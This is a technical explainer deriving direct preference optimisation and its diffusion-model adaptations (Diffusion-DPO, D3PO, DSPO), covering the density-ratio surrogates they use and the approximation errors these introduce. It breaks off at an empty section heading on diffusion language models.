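# Adapting direct preference optimisation to diffusion models: density ratios, reference models and the binary cross-entropy objective

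## Preference pairs, direct preference optimisation and diffusion models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on comparisons between pairs of outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for language models as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. Diffusion models, which include most image generators and some newer language models, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Training on preferences can also help these models, because one that imitates its training images well may still miss details of a prompt or make pictures that people dislike. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 applied a diffusion version of DPO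 to their large base models.

DPO is hard to adapt to diffusion models because its loss contains the probability of a finished output. An ordinary language model can compute this probability in a single pass, but computing it with a diffusion model takes too much computation to be practical during training. Diffusion versions of DPO therefore use substitutes for it.

### The preference pair and the Bradley–Terry model

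A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt $c$. A person, or a scoring model used in their place, has chosen the better one. The chosen output is the preferred sample, $x_w$ (for "winner"), and the other is the rejected sample, $x_l$ (for "loser"). Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because people who couldn't paint a picture themselves can still choose the better of two.

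Learning from such choices requires an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden score, the reward $r(c,x)$, and makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,x_w)}}{e^{r(c,x_w)} + e^{r(c,x_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent.

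These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The model also places all the outputs for a prompt on one scale. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at three to one, then A must beat C at nine to one. DPO inherits this assumption, but real raters may not be so consistent, particularly when they weigh the beauty of an image against its fidelity to the prompt.

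In RLHF, developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(c,x_w)-r(c,x_l))$ over the collected pairs. Each training step raises the preferred sample's reward relative to the other's, with the largest effect on pairs that the current rewards rank wrongly. The developers then train the generator to produce samples with high rewards.

### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

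That second stage has a standard objective:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The model in training is $p_\theta$. The reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs that the trained model generates; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Multiplying it by a factor beta ($\beta$) and subtracting the result from the reward penalises the trained model for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and without a penalty the trained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring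 answers.

Reinforcement learning can maximise this objective, but the generator has to produce fresh samples throughout training, and several large networks have to run at the same time. DPO avoids this by first solving the maximisation problem analytically.

Both terms of the objective are averages over the same outputs, so they merge into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

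$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} - \frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right]$$

The next step moves the reward into the denominator of the fraction. Define a new distribution

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\, e^{r(c,x)/\beta}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\, e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) - \log Z(c)$. Since $Z(c)$ does not depend on $p$, only the divergence matters, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when its two distributions coincide. The best model is therefore $p^*$: the reference model, reweighted towards outputs with high reward.

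A smaller $\beta$ lets the reward pull the optimal model further from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference model generates B 10 per cent of the time. The optimal model generates B 23 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 45 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, add that a small beta brings less diverse outputs and a greater risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

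For real prompts the formula is of little direct use, because $Z(c)$ sums over every possible answer or image. But it can be turned round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

The fraction is a density ratio, the probability of a sample under one model divided by its probability under another. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of this ratio is 0.84 for B and −0.16 for A. Neither number equals the true reward, because both omit the term $\log Z$. This term is the same for A and B, so it cancels when we subtract, and the difference of 1 matches the difference in true rewards.

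That is why the pair is so useful. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels. (A binary cross-entropy loss, which labels each sample separately, has no partner to cancel it against.) Putting the trained model in the place of $p^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed choices gives the DPO loss:

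$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(c,x_w,x_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_w) - \hat r(x_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x) = \beta\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big]$$

Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. The quantity $\hat r$, which is $\beta$ times the log density ratio, serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. They also prove that if the reference model gives every output some probability, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither preferences nor the optimal model. This result describes what a sufficiently flexible model could represent and doesn't guarantee that a particular network, trained on a finite set of pairs, will reach the optimum.

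At the start of training the two models are normally identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gradient then raises the log-probability of $x_w$ and lowers that of $x_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x_l) - \hat r(x_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. This weight is close to zero for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and large for a pair in the wrong order. The weighting seems to matter in practice, because the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues left it out. With the weighting, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the standard reinforcement-learning method, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and dialogue.

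### Why a language model can compute the ratio

Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, and its logarithm a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The answers in a preference dataset are already known, so one pass through the network produces all $L$ terms at once. The DPO loss for a pair needs four such sums, one for each answer under each model. If the trained model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the reference gives it −42, the log ratio is +2. If they give the rejected answer −45 and −44, its log ratio is −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the argument of the sigmoid is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. This calculation is exact apart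 from rounding.

### How diffusion models work

A diffusion model has two processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process destroys data and involves no learning. It takes a clean sample $x_0$, such as an image, and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, there is a shortcut to any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

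As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise in $x_t$. The noise schedule sets these values. Many papers specify the schedule by the variance added at each step, written $\beta_t$, which is unrelated to the beta in DPO. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) points out that $1-\bar\alpha_t$ defines the schedule equally well. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses 1,000 steps and increases $\beta_t$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves almost nothing of the image by the last step.

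The reverse process is the part that the model learns. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy sample, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt, and predicts the noise that went into the sample. One training step draws a clean sample, a random $t$ and a random $\epsilon$, mixes them by the formula above and lowers the denoising error:

$$\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

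Training thus never runs the whole chain. Even a perfect network would have some error, because many combinations of image and noise lead to the same $x_t$. The best possible prediction is the average of the noise over all of them. A denoising error therefore depends partly on the noise level and the particular draw of noise, so on its own it is a poor measure of how probable an image is.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards:

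$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

with $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. The bracket removes part of the predicted noise, and the last term adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$, except at the final step. Each step is thus a draw from a Gaussian distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$ whose centre the network supplies. The early steps settle the overall composition and the later ones fill in detail.

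The denoising error does have a link to probability, through the evidence lower bound (ELBO). This is a computable quantity that never exceeds the model's log-likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T)}{q(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid x_0)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the forward process, and the formula omits the prompt for brevity. The average is over noisy versions of $x_0$, which take little compute to produce. Ho and colleagues showed that the bound splits into one term per step, and that nearly every term is a denoising error times a weight that depends on the step, plus a constant. Reducing the weighted errors therefore raises the bound.

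They then dropped the weights because the images came out better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using the unweighted error improved the FID score (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17. The bound on the likelihood became slightly worse, going from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. The loss that gives the best images therefore differs slightly from the one that tracks likelihood, which matters when the loss is used to estimate a density ratio.

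Many recent image generators use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. In the simplest version, described in *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024), the noisy sample lies on a straight line between noise and data, $x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$. Time runs from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$, the reverse of the diffusion convention. The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, $x - \epsilon$, again by minimising a squared error. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities by solving an ordinary differential equation, adding no further randomness. Lai and colleagues treat flow matching and diffusion as essentially equivalent when the starting distribution is Gaussian, so squared velocity error takes the place of squared noise error.

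Words can't be slightly blurred, so masked diffusion models for text add noise by replacing tokens with a mask symbol. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaDA, a model with eight billion parameters, as its main example. Each training step draws a masking level $t$ between 0 and 1, masks roughly that share of the tokens, and has the network predict them from all the visible tokens on both sides. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the correct masked tokens, divided by $t$. Generation starts from a fully masked answer. At each step the network predicts every masked token, and the sampler keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the rest again, until no masks remain. LLaDA performs about as well as LLaMA3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size.

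### The missing probability

DPO requires $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, the probability of the finished sample. A diffusion model defines it as an integral over everything that might have happened on the way:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

For a single path, the product is easy to calculate because it has one Gaussian density per step. But countless paths can produce the same image, and the image's probability is an integral over all of them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with 1,000 steps the integral has about three million dimensions. A preference dataset contains only the final images, and there may be no record of a path, for example when another model made the image. Masked diffusion has the same problem in discrete form. Ten tokens revealed one at a time can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and Li and colleagues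 describe the intractable log-likelihood as a significant barrier to reusing the reinforcement-learning methods of autoregressive models.

Flow matching allows an unbiased estimate of the likelihood because its path is deterministic, as Lipman and colleagues note, but the estimate requires solving a differential equation while tracking how the flow expands and contracts space. Earlier flow models were trained on this likelihood, and simulating the flow and differentiating through it took so much computation that researchers turned to flow matching. DPO would bring that computation back for both samples in every pair, and would also require their likelihoods under the reference model.

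The ELBO is the obvious replacement, and with it the denoising error; Diffusion-DPO, the pairwise loss for image models, uses differences of such errors. The replacement is not exact, though. Let $G$ stand for the amount by which a model's log-likelihood exceeds its ELBO on a given sample. Then

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)} = \big(\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}\big) + \big(G_\theta - G_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

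Both values of $G$ are non-negative, but their difference can be positive or negative, so subtracting one lower bound from the other gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the log ratio. The error is zero at the start of training, when the two models are the same, but it can grow as training moves them apart, as intended.

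## Estimating the density ratio of an image diffusion model

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which gets around the missing probability by comparing whole denoising paths instead of finished images, because the paths' probabilities are easy to compute. The derivation below combines later restatements by Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, and by Lai and colleagues. It ends in a loss made of four denoising errors, but only some of its steps are exact.

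### Rewards for whole denoising paths

A path $x_{0:T}$ is the full sequence of states from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$. Suppose that each path has a reward $R(c,x_{0:T})$, and define the reward of an image as the average over the paths that could have produced it:

$$r(c,x_0)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)}\big[R(c,x_{0:T})\big]$$

The distribution in the subscript is the path posterior, which is the probability of each path given the final image $x_0$. If the reward depends only on the final image, every path to that image has the same $R$, so averaging over paths leaves $R$ unchanged.

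Moving the KL penalty from images to paths as well changes the problem. The divergence between two path distributions equals the divergence between their final images plus the average divergence between their path posteriors. The new penalty is therefore at least as large as the old one, so the new objective is a lower bound on the original.

From here the DPO argument carries over exactly. The best path distribution is the reference model's, reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$, so

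$$R(c,x_{0:T})=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

As before, $Z(c)$ cancels within a pair, and putting the trained model in the place of $p^*$ gives the loss for that pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

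The superscripts mark the paths of the preferred and rejected samples, and the average is over both path posteriors. Since the two models start from the same distribution of pure noise, the logarithm of each path ratio is a sum of one-step terms:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

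Let $\Delta_t$ be the term for step $t$ on the preferred path minus the same term on the rejected path. A sum of $T$ terms is $T$ times their average, so the loss exactly equals $-\log\sigma(\beta T\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t])$, where the average now also runs over a random step $t$.

It is still impractical. Sampling from the path posterior means running the model so that it ends at a given image, and there is generally no formula for that. The posterior changes with the parameters during training, which makes the gradients noisy. A path also has hundreds of steps, each of which would need a density under both models for both images.

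### Jensen's inequality and the forward process

The function $-\log\sigma(u)$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at an average is never greater than the average of its values. Moving the averages over $t$ and $x_t$ outside the function therefore gives an upper bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x^w_t,\,x^l_t}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\,\mathbb{E}_{x^w_{t-1},\,x^l_{t-1}}[\Delta_t]\big)\Big]$$

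The average over $x_{t-1}$ stays inside because it has a closed form. One random step per pair now gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, so training can process single steps instead of whole paths.

The looseness of the bound depends on how much the argument of the sigmoid varies between draws. Suppose that half of the draws give $3$ and the other half $-1$. The loss at their average, $1$, is 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 0.68. If every draw gave $1$, the two sides of the bound would be equal.

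Diffusion-DPO next approximates the path posterior with the forward process $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ and draws the noisy states from it. Each state then takes one line of arithmetic to compute, and the draws no longer depend on the parameters, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$. Kim and colleagues make this replacement before applying Jensen's inequality and reach the same formula. Because they approximate first, the bound holds for the approximated loss.

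The log ratio of the two path probabilities, averaged over the forward process, is exactly $\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}$. Using the forward process in place of the model's reverse process therefore introduces the uncontrolled error $G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}}$. This replacement adds no error in two ideal cases. If the model fits its data perfectly, its reverse process retraces the forward process, and the two distributions over paths coincide. They also coincide at the optimum of preference training that starts from such a reference model, provided that the reward depends only on the final image, because reweighting paths by their endpoint doesn't change the relative probabilities of the routes to each endpoint. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, and the mismatch is probably larger for images that the model would seldom generate, such as the output of another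 generator.

### From Gaussian steps to denoising errors

What remains is the average over $x_{t-1}$. Once $x_0$ and $x_t$ are known, the forward process gives a Gaussian distribution for the state between them, $q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)$. Adding and subtracting its logarithm turns the log ratio into two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

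The divergence between two Gaussians with fixed variances is the squared distance between their centres, divided by twice the variance of the second, plus a constant. That constant is the same for both models and cancels. The centres differ only through the predicted noise, so the right-hand side equals

$$\lambda_t\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\Big),\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

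This reduction is exact if both models use the same variance $\sigma_t^2$ in their denoising steps. The trained model has raised the probability of a step, making the log ratio positive, when it predicts the added noise better than the reference does.

The last change is a matter of choice. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and $\sigma_t^2=1-\alpha_t$, the weight $\lambda_t$ falls from about 0.5 at the lowest noise level to about 0.01 at the highest. Diffusion-DPO drops this variation and gives every step the same weight, as Ho and colleagues did in ordinary training. With $\kappa$ for the total scale, the loss is

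$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\kappa\big[(d^w_\theta-d^w_{\text{ref}})-(d^l_\theta-d^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $d^w_\theta=\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2$ is the trained model's denoising error on the preferred image, and the other three terms follow the same pattern (with velocity errors in flow-matching models).

Papers write the scale differently. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) keeps $T$ and the step weight separate from $\beta$, while Kim and colleagues combine all three into a single $\beta$. With 1,000 steps, the value of $\beta$ can thus differ a thousandfold between two descriptions of the same training run. Programs also often average the squared error over the numbers in an image instead of summing it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers, so a scale of 2,500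 on averaged errors equals about 0.15 on summed ones.

### The algorithm, with a worked example

One training step on one pair goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt $c$ with its preferred image $x_w$ and rejected image $x_l$ from the dataset.
2. Draw one time step $t$, and Gaussian noise $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$ for the two images.
3. Mix each image with its noise to obtain $x^w_t$ and $x^l_t$.
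4. Run the trained network on both noisy images, and the frozen reference network on the same two. These are the four network evaluations.
5. Compute the four denoising errors, insert them in the loss and update the trained network. Only its two evaluations need gradients.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes using separate noise for the two images, as Kim and colleagues do. Lai and colleagues use the same noise for both to reduce variance. Either approach works, but the trained and reference networks must receive identical inputs for each image, as the following numbers show.

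| | Trained model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on preferred image | 0.1996 | 0.2000 | −0.0004 |
| Error on rejected image | 0.3002 | 0.3000 | +0.0002 |

The bracket in the loss is $-0.0004-0.0002=-0.0006$. With a total scale of 2,500, the argument of the sigmoid (the logit) is $1.5$. The modelled probability that a person prefers $x_w$ is $\sigma(1.5)\approx0.82$, and the loss is $-\log 0.82\approx0.20$. At the start of training, the logit was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

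The trained model's errors differ from the reference model's by at most 0.2 per cent, and this is enough to move the probability from 50 to 82 per cent. The scale has to be large because these differences are so small. The errors on the two images differ by far more, about 0.1, but that gap is weak evidence of preference, since one image may have more fine texture or a harder noise sample. Without the reference errors, the logit would be about 250. Subtracting them removes the difficulty that both networks share, but only if both receive the same noisy image.

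The logit depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. Trained errors of 0.2002 and 0.3008 would also give a logit of 1.5, even though the trained model would then be worse than the reference on both images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO can raise both errors.

Lai and colleagues end their own derivation with just the weighted bracket, without the logarithm and the sigmoid. It pushes the errors in the same directions, but it is a different loss because, without the sigmoid, it can fall indefinitely as the error on the rejected image grows.

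### Noisy states from the model's own sampling path

D3PO, a method published at about the same time, instead uses the noisy states that the model passes through as it generates both images (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023, *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*). Yang, Tao and colleagues estimate that applying DPO to a whole path would take more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory, because the computer must hold the gradients for 20 to 50 intermediate images at about 6 gigabytes each. D3PO therefore updates the model one step at a time.

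The method treats denoising as a sequence of decisions, in the manner of reinforcement learning. The state is the current noisy image with its prompt and step number, and the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. In the main setting, the model starts twice from the same noise and takes 20 random steps to each of two images. A person picks the better image, and every step then contributes a loss:

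$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

The sampler produced both $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, and each ratio is a quotient of two known Gaussian densities, so D3PO needs neither forward noising nor an approximation of the path posterior.

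It makes up for this with assumptions about which steps deserve credit. The person judges only the final images, and Yang and colleagues assume that every step on the preferred path was better than the corresponding step on the other. They compare this with game-playing programs that reward every move of a won game. The assumption can easily fail, for instance when a path's early steps set up a good composition and its last few spoil a hand. In *Rethinking DPO style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that existing DPO methods in general give biased estimates of the reward at intermediate steps, which can put noisy pairs in the wrong order.

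The theory also has a gap. Yang and colleagues replace the reward with the expected future reward of a step and write the optimal step distribution as $p_{\text{ref}}$ times an exponential of that value, but they omit the normalising constant. This constant depends on the current noisy image, so it cancels at the first step, where both paths start from the same noise. It may not cancel at later steps, where the two images have diverged. In Diffusion-DPO the constant depends only on the prompt and always cancels.

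D3PO worked in Yang and colleagues' tests despite both problems. When a computed score such as file size or predicted beauty replaced the human judge, D3PO performed nearly as well as methods that train on the score itself, though it used only the ranking of the images. Yang and colleagues also collected human choices on 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Afterwards, raters compared the images of four models on 300 prompts and chose D3PO's as the best match to the text 55.7 per cent of the time, against 14.7 per cent for the original model.

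For most users, the practical difference will matter more than the theoretical one. Diffusion-DPO works with any existing collection of image pairs, whatever produced them, whereas D3PO needs new images with their complete denoising paths and someone to judge them during training.

Kim and colleagues propose a compromise. They object that Diffusion-DPO takes its training target from a finished image, while at generation time the model must move from one noisy state to the next without one. Their method still uses the forward process to make $x_t$, but its target is another network's prediction instead of the added noise. In one version, the targets come from two copies of the model, one fine-tuned on preferred images and the other on rejected images. In another, the reference model supplies both targets, once with the full prompt and once with 40 to 70 per cent of the prompt's tokens deleted.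 On the same pairs, the second version raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, to 0.505, against 0.484 for Diffusion-DPO. This is some evidence that the choice of target matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the forward approximation, because the shortened prompts also give the new method information that Diffusion-DPO lacks.

### DSPO and the charge of estimation error

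Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025) argue in *DSPO* that methods borrowed from language models give diffusion models only an estimated loss, which may limit the results. They describe the original DPO loss as an upper bound on the Diffusion-DPO loss, but this is backwards, since Jensen's inequality puts the single-step loss above the path loss. Their objection still holds, because an upper bound can fall without the loss beneath it falling.

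Their alternative, direct score preference optimisation (DSPO), returns to the kind of loss used in pretraining. The score of a noisy image is the gradient of its log-density with respect to the image, and a noise-predicting network estimates it up to a known negative factor. By Bayes' rule, the score of images that people prefer is the ordinary score plus a correction:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c)+\gamma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_t)-\hat r(x^l_t)\big)$$

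With $\gamma=1$ this is Bayes' rule as it stands, and Zhu and colleagues use that value. DSPO trains the network to match this target on noisy versions of the preferred image. After simplification the loss is

$$\Big\|(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon^w)-\beta a\,(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}})\Big\|^2,\qquad a=1-\sigma\big(\hat r(x^w_t)-\hat r(x^l_t)\big)$$

with both predictions made at $x^w_t$. The weight $a$ has the same form as the weight in the DPO gradient. Where it is near zero, only the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image remains. Where it is large, the target overshoots. Holding $a$ fixed, with $\beta a=0.1$, the loss is zero when $\epsilon_\theta$ equals the true noise plus 11 per cent of the gap between the true noise and the reference's prediction. The rejected image has no denoising term of its own and enters only through $a$.

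This removes the Jensen step but keeps the surrogate. The implicit reward $\hat r$ inside $a$ is again the trained model's denoising error minus the reference's, multiplied by a negative factor, at a single noise level. Zhu and colleagues also drop two step-dependent factors from their derived formula, one of them because omitting it worked well in their experiments. DSPO therefore also has estimation errors, but in different places.

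The experiments don't settle the question either. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSPO's images scored higher than the original model's on HPS, an automatic measure of preference, for 84.8 per cent of prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, against 70.2 per cent for Diffusion-DPO. But plain supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images reached 84.2 per cent, so most of DSPO's lead on this measure could come from the denoising term on preferred images, whatever the quality of the density ratio. The larger SDXL model already produces better images than those in the dataset. Fine-tuning it on preferred images made it worse, and Zhu and colleagues replaced the data in their target with the reference model. DSPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO on HPS was smaller there, at 80.0 against 76.2 per cent, and Diffusion-DPO did slightly better on another automatic measure, PickScore. When Kim and colleagues trained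 models with both methods on the same generated pairs, the two methods tied on GenEval at 0.484.

### The surrogate as a measurement

A more direct test comes from materials science. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare pairs of crystals by their electronic band structures, and used the answers to steer a diffusion model that generates crystals. They needed a reliable value for the margin, the difference between a pair's two log density ratios, to estimate how many of the experts' answers were mistakes. They list three drawbacks of the Diffusion-DPO surrogate for this purpose.

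One problem is that it bounds the loss and not the margin. By the derivation above, a pair whose average loss is at most 0.68 could have a margin of 1 or 5, and once the forward process has replaced the path posterior, even the bound on the loss is uncertain. This may be tolerable for training, since the gradients can still point in a useful direction, but it is a serious defect when measuring how strongly a model prefers one sample.

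The surrogate is also random, because it depends on the time step and the noise. This randomness slows training. It also increases the loss, because training applies a convex function to each draw before averaging, as in the example with logits of $3$ and $-1$.

The remaining drawback applies mainly to crystal models. A crystal model denoises the lattice, the atom positions and the atom types together, and its error for the positions is a score-matching error whose absolute scale has no meaning as a log-probability. An ordinary image model has no such component, but the scale of its error also loses its strict meaning once the weights $\lambda_t$ are removed, so the drawback applies to image models to some extent.

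Okabe and colleagues measured the consequences on 2,714 comparisons with labels computed from a formula. They reversed a known share of the labels and estimated that share twice, once from margins computed with the surrogate and once from the exact margins described below.

| Labels reversed | Estimate from exact margin | Estimate from surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
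| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

The surrogate overstated the share of reversed labels by 18 to 21 percentage points every time. When no labels were reversed, it gave 193 comparisons a probability of reversal above 95 per cent, while the exact margin gave none a probability above 50 per cent. On the experts' real answers, the surrogate gave an error rate of 20 per cent and the exact margin gave 5 per cent. A noisy margin will sometimes be large and have the wrong sign, and the estimator cannot distinguish such a pair from one with a mistaken label.

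These results count against treating the surrogate as a calibrated reward. They are weaker evidence against using it as a training loss, because the experiment measured label errors, not the quality of generated samples. The surrogate comes from a fine-tuned generator and the exact margin from a separate scoring network, so the experiment compares two whole procedures.

The remedy builds on *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Kawata, Oko and colleagues, 2025), which optimises a probability distribution directly instead of a network's parameters. Okabe and colleagues freeze the generator and train a network $r$ that assigns a number to a finished crystal. They define the improved distribution, $Q_r$, as the reference model reweighted by $e^{r(x,c)}$, the same form as the optimal model in DPO. The margin of a pair under $Q_r$ is then exactly $r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)$,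 and computing it requires no density, bound or random draw. However, $r$ may still fail to reflect what the experts want.

In effect this brings back the separate reward model that DPO had removed. It also leaves open how to sample from $Q_r$. At every denoising step, the frozen generator of Okabe and colleagues proposes 32 continuations, and the sampler picks one at random, favouring those that another network predicts will end in a high reward. That network learns the average of a logarithm, but the theory requires the logarithm of an average. By Jensen's inequality, even its ideal output is too low, so the samples follow $Q_r$ only approximately. The approximation now occurs during generation instead of training, and the 32 proposals per step add computation for every new crystal, whereas a model fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO needs no more computation to run than the original.

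## Estimating the density ratio of a diffusion language model

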